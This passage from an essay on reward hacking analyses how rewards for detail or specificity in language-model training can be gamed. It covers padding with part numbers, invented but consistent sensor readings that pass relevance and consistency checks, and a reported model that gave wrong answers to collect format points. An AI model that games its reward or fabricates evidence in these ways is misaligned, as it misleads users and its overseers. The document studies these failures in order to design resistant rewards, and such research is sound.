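Average scores can favor a less informative model even though the measure never ranks a less informative answer above a more informative one. A model that always pads averages a score of 1 and provides no information, while a model that gives the informative answer 40% of the time and the vague one 60% averages a score of 0.8 and provides an average of 0.8 bits. To rule out every such reversal on this question, the score would have to equal a × information + b, with a greater than zero.

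The theorem doesn't strictly cover real language models. It assumes a finite environment, which a model with a length limit satisfies if the "state" is the question plus the text so far. But the theorem also assumes that the set of possible policies contains an open subset, and a real network's set doesn't. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible answers of 50 tokens, and a network with ten billion parameters can't adjust all their probabilities independently. For infinite policy sets without an open subset, Skalse and colleagues found that unhackable proxies exist in some cases and not in others. The pump example needs only two policies, though, and a network could plausibly learn either.

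A proxy can also be hackable without being hacked in training. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since it counts reversals that training may never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead says reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for a proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as the model before training. The proxy must also have been correlated with the true reward under that base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict.

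Which padding counts as hacking depends on the definition. If a model provided 0.8 bits of information on average before training and none afterward, its padding can count as hacking under both definitions. If it still provides 0.8 bits but now adds a page of part numbers, the padding isn't hacking under the base-policy definition unless the true reward includes a penalty for taking up the reader's time.

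### Scoring what a reader learns

A measure can escape premise 1 by including the question and a reader. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model with such a reward:

1. A language model turns a trivia question with a known answer into an open-ended request for a paragraph.
2. The model in training writes the paragraph.
3. A reader receives the paragraph and the original question, then assigns probabilities to possible answers.
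4. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

This is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means the average reward is highest only when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. Human readers would be too slow for training, so the team used two small models as the reader. One extracts candidate answers from the paragraph, and the other assigns their probabilities. Training also penalizes drift from the starting model, which limits how far it can exploit the reader's mistakes.

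For the pump, the engineer's initial forecast of 25% for each cause scores log₂ 0.25, or −2. A truism, a repeated claim or a part number should leave the forecast unchanged and add nothing to the score. A careless reader might still become more confident after reading the same claim five times.

Invented detail is harder for a measure to resist. Suppose the model makes up the gravel-like rattle, which would raise the engineer's probability for cavitation to 75%. The score rises by 1.58 if cavitation is the cause and falls by 1.58 if it isn't. If the model gives cavitation a 60% probability, inventing the rattle raises its score by 0.32 on average. Reporting "60% cavitation, with the rest split evenly" would raise it by 0.40, so the honest report scores higher on average.

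Reader-based scoring discourages exaggeration, but it doesn't require the evidence to be real, because the reward depends only on the forecast. An invented symptom that is 4.5 times as likely under cavitation as under the other causes would bring the engineer's forecast to exactly 60% and score as well as the honest statement.

It can also reward breadth when the model doesn't know which question the reader will have to answer. Suppose the reader has a 5% chance of being asked for the bearing's part number, and would otherwise give the right number a 1% probability. Including the number then adds 0.05 × 6.6, or 0.33 bits, on average. Rewarding that detail is reasonable in a reference article about the pump, but the detail doesn't help someone diagnosing the failure. A developer can avoid rewarding it by scoring the reader only on the question the user asked.

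Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore background knowledge because they were interested in users who rely heavily on the model. As a result, a truism can count as new information if the reader's question happens to be about it.

The method worked for its intended purpose. Readers of the trained model's paragraphs were at least about as accurate as readers of a model trained directly for factuality, and their confidence matched their accuracy much better. Human readers confirmed this on trivia questions. The study didn't measure padding, but its sample biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne ends with a sentence that would fit any successful designer: "His innovative designs have helped teams achieve success on the track." The model hadn't trained on biographies, so this is only a hint, but it is what one would expect from a reward that filler neither raises nor lowers.

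The more serious limit is that the reward can't be computed without the correct answer. A developer who doesn't have the answer could reward the reader's certainty instead, but then the invented rattle would get 0.79 bits whatever the real cause was, and a confident guess would get the full 2 bits.

### Counting the answers left open

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) comes closer to a measure that needs no answer key. It treats a claim as more specific when the claim leaves fewer answers possible, and it estimates the possible answers from a model's own uncertainty.

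For each question, the method samples 100 answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and groups them by meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds similar ones to form larger and larger sets. GPT-4o then writes a claim for each set, meant to cover every answer in the set and none outside it. For a question about where Pepi Litman was born, the method can loosen "Kiev / Kyiv" to "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine".

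The method is meant to make doubtful answers safely vague, but its count of the sampled answers a claim leaves open could also serve as a specificity measure. Suppose 55 of 100 sampled answers blame cavitation, 25 bearing wear, 15 a seal leak and 5 an electrical fault. "Cavitation stopped the pump" leaves 55 answers open, while "Cavitation or bearing wear stopped the pump" leaves 80. Giving the seal's part number leaves all 100 open, so it adds nothing to the score, however exact it is. Truisms and repeated claims add nothing either.

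But using this count as a reward would favor unpopular guesses. "An electrical fault stopped the pump" leaves only 5 answers open, which makes it the most specific diagnosis and, by the model's own estimate, the least likely. The published method avoids this by using labeled questions to choose how many sampled answers a claim must cover to reach a target accuracy. On the held-out half of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy stayed within the predicted range. This calibration requires questions with known answers. Reusing a calibration from easier questions on ones without known answers assumes that the model's errors are similar on both.

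The claims also need checking. A model fine-tuned on these rewrites replaced a man's exact birthday with "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which mentions a birthdate but rules out almost no dates.

### Testing each detail against rival answers

The same idea can apply to single details, so that a detail counts only if rival answers disagree about it. The test below is the author's own analysis, not a published method, and has not been tried in training.

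First, a model that isn't being trained supplies the rival answers. An LLM judge that isn't shown which answer the detail came from then estimates how likely the detail would be if each rival were correct. The detail's score is the amount of information about the question that those probabilities imply, which is zero if they are equal. The table uses made-up probabilities and four causes that start out equally likely.

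| Detail | Cavitation | Bearing wear | Seal leak | Electrical fault | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pump moves fluid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| The seal is part 7741-B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 bits |
| The motor's windings are intact | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.26 bits |
| Inlet pressure was 0.38 bar | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.79 bits |
| Inlet pressure was 0.3814 bar | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.79 bits |

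The part number and the extra digits in the pressure reading earn nothing, because they are equally unlikely under every cause.

The test has to score details together, or it would discard facts that are useful only in combination, such as an error code and its meaning. Scoring facts separately also lets trivial ones add up to a high score. A judge might decide that a service in February makes bearing wear slightly less likely and award 0.04 bits. Fifty facts like that would score 2 bits, as much as a complete diagnosis. If the judge scores each fact given all the earlier ones, the average total can't exceed the 2 bits of uncertainty the engineer started with.

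The result also depends on which rivals are listed. If someone had closed an inlet valve by mistake and no rival included that possibility, evidence of the closed valve could look irrelevant. If the model in training supplied its own rivals, it could learn to invent weak ones that make its padding look decisive. The test also gives no credit for background common to every rival, including the explanation of vapour bubbles that an apprentice needs.

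The test's largest gap is that it doesn't check whether a claim is true. "Cavitation stopped the pump" and "An electrical fault stopped the pump" both score 2 bits without any evidence. The test can keep irrelevant detail from being rewarded, but something else has to discourage wrong answers.

### Paying for detail only when another condition holds

If measures are combined to resist gaming, the way they are combined matters. *QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining rewards for correctness and for following a required format, while training a 30-billion-parameter model to search the web for answers to difficult medical questions. With an additive reward, the model earned points for the format whether or not the answer was correct, so it learned to give an answer, even a wrong one, to earn those points. The format score rose steadily, while correctness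 fluctuated without clearly improving.

They replaced this with a conditional reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{if the answer is correct and the format is right,} \\ 0.8 & \text{if the answer is correct and the format is wrong,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Correctness and format then improved together. In the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) also directs readers to correctness conditions when the training reward rises but test results fall.

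Lin and colleagues note that the model exploited the format reward even though it was a small part of the total. Their training formula suggests why. The model answers each question eight times, and the size of the update for answer i depends on

$$\frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Suppose all eight answers are wrong, and four of them earn 0.1 for format. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the formula gives +1 for the well-formatted answers and −1 for the rest. It gives the same values when four answers are right and earn a full point each, and the other four earn nothing. So when answers differ only in a small side reward, dividing by the standard deviation makes the training signal as large as if they differed in correctness.

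A small additive reward for detail should behave the same way. It would matter most on questions where every answer is wrong, which is where the incentive to pad is strongest. A conditional reward gives all eight wrong answers zero, so they produce no update.

The condition doesn't prevent padding after a correct diagnosis. If a correct answer earns 0.8 and detail can add 0.2, the model can still gain that 0.2 by adding part numbers. The detail also has to meet a condition, such as the rival-answer test.

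A reward for detail can't depend on correctness when nobody knows the answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that real medical research questions are often open-ended, with no definitive answer. For those, they mixed examples of long answers into the training data and relied on skills carrying over from questions with known answers. Medical experts preferred the resulting reports to a baseline's 48.9% of the time and preferred the baseline's 27.7% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it tests whether search skills transfer rather than testing a reward for detail.

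Consistency could be a substitute because checking it needs no answer key. The reward would be G × D, where G is 1 if the answers pass a consistency check and 0 if they don't, and D is the credit from the rival-answer test. A service date earns nothing because its D is zero. Naming the cause earns 2 bits if the model doesn't contradict itself, so with a 30% risk of contradiction it earns 1.4 bits on average. The date was the safer choice under the additive reward considered at the start, and multiplication removes that advantage. However, a wrong diagnosis still earns the full 2 bits if the model always repeats it.

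### How much better informing has to pay

An imperfect measure can still be useful. It may be enough that it rewards informing the reader more than padding, after allowing for how hard each is for the model. If that margin is wide, a few scoring errors shouldn't matter.

Optimization reduces the margin between informative and padded answers by searching for padded answers that the measure scores too high. If an informative answer scores 2 standard deviations above the average padded answer, and padded scores are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of ten padded answers will be about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, still below the informative one. The highest of 100 will be about 2.5 above it, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Lin and colleagues' model wrote 128 answers per training step. A margin that seems large enough in a test of ten examples can therefore disappear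 early in training.

If the measure's errors are always smaller than the margin, no amount of search will overcome that margin. This is a reason to prefer measures that give padding a score of exactly zero over measures that only score it lower on average. Testers should also look for the worst error they can find, because the average error is a poor guide to the errors that training will reach.

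Small changes in a reward's weights can also matter. In Chen and colleagues' factuality training, raising the weight on detail to 0.1 pushed the win rate below 50% despite a relevance reward. Skalse and colleagues describe cases where the true reward rises with the proxy at first, then collapses while the proxy keeps rising. They recommend limiting either the available policies or the optimization, and validating a trained model before deployment.

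The margin means something different when the model lacks the answer. The model can't give an informative response, so the alternative to padding is "I don't know", which a specificity measure is supposed to score low. A developer could reward that response separately, but this might train the model to refuse questions it could have answered.

### A false detail that passes every test

Suppose the model makes up "Inlet pressure fell to 0.38 bar at 06:37" and repeats it whenever anyone asks. The detail is relevant, favors cavitation over the rival causes, adds to what the engineer knew, and never contradicts the rest of the answer. It would pass the rival-answer test, the relevance check and the consistency check.

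More consistency questions might expose an invented detail. A pressure of 0.38 bar has implications for the flow rate, the alarms and the state of the metal, and the model could contradict itself on any of them. If each of 20 follow-up questions has an independent 5% chance of producing a contradiction, the invention goes undetected 36% of the time. However, training on this check could teach the model to make things up more consistently. The model would lose points for giving 0.38 bar once and 0.42 the next time, but not for always inventing the same typical value.

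Questioning the model cannot close this gap entirely. Two pumps could have the same model number, and the model could give the same answer to the same question about each, even though the inlet pressure fell in one and stayed normal in the other. If the measure receives only the question, the answer, the model's replies and a judge's general knowledge, its inputs are the same in both cases, so its scores must be too. The argument is the same as the proof of premise 2, with a fact about the world in place of the question.

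The measure therefore needs some evidence that differs between the two pumps, such as the pressure log or an inspection. Occasional checks can be enough if the penalty is large enough that inventing details lowers the score on average. An engineer can eventually open the pump, but a forecast ten years ahead may not be checked until long after training has finished.

### An experiment to measure resistance

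Simulated pump failures would allow a fair test, because the experimenters would know every cause while the measures under test would not. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Generate several thousand failures, each with a known cause, sensor readings and a maintenance log full of unrelated facts. In a third of them, make the readings compatible with every cause.
2. Give the readings and log to a model, and ask why the pump failed.
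3. Train copies of the same model on different rewards: a count of names and numbers plus a consistency check, a Core-filtered score, the rival-answer test multiplied by consistency, and a reader's score based on the true cause.
4. At regular intervals, show the answers to new readers who can't see the log, and record the probability they give to the true cause.
5. Compare every detail with the simulator's records, and label it as informative, trivial, repeated, irrelevant or invented.

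The other three rewards can be judged by how closely they approach the reward based on the true cause. Each reward needs several training runs, since many of the published comparisons use only one run per setting. The readers in step 4 should include people, because a model could learn to exploit an artificial reader.

A measure resists padding, at least up to the amount of training tested, if the readers' forecasts improve or hold steady as the training score rises, and fails if they get worse. Reporting the point at which the forecasts are most accurate would show developers how far they can optimize for the measure before accuracy falls. Deleting details one at a time and repeating the forecasts would show which details the readers had used.

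If the argument is right, training on the count should fill the answers with dates and part numbers. If it doesn't, premise 3 fails in this setting. Training on the rival-answer test should remove most of those details but increase invented readings, especially where the real readings don't identify the cause. If the model expresses uncertainty in those cases instead, consistent falsehoods may be less of a practical problem than the argument implies.

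An experimenter can run a pilot without training a model, by instructing an existing one to get the highest score it can without helping to identify the cause. A measure that fails this test isn't ready to be a reward, and one that passes still needs the full experiment, because training may turn up kinds of padding that prompting did not.
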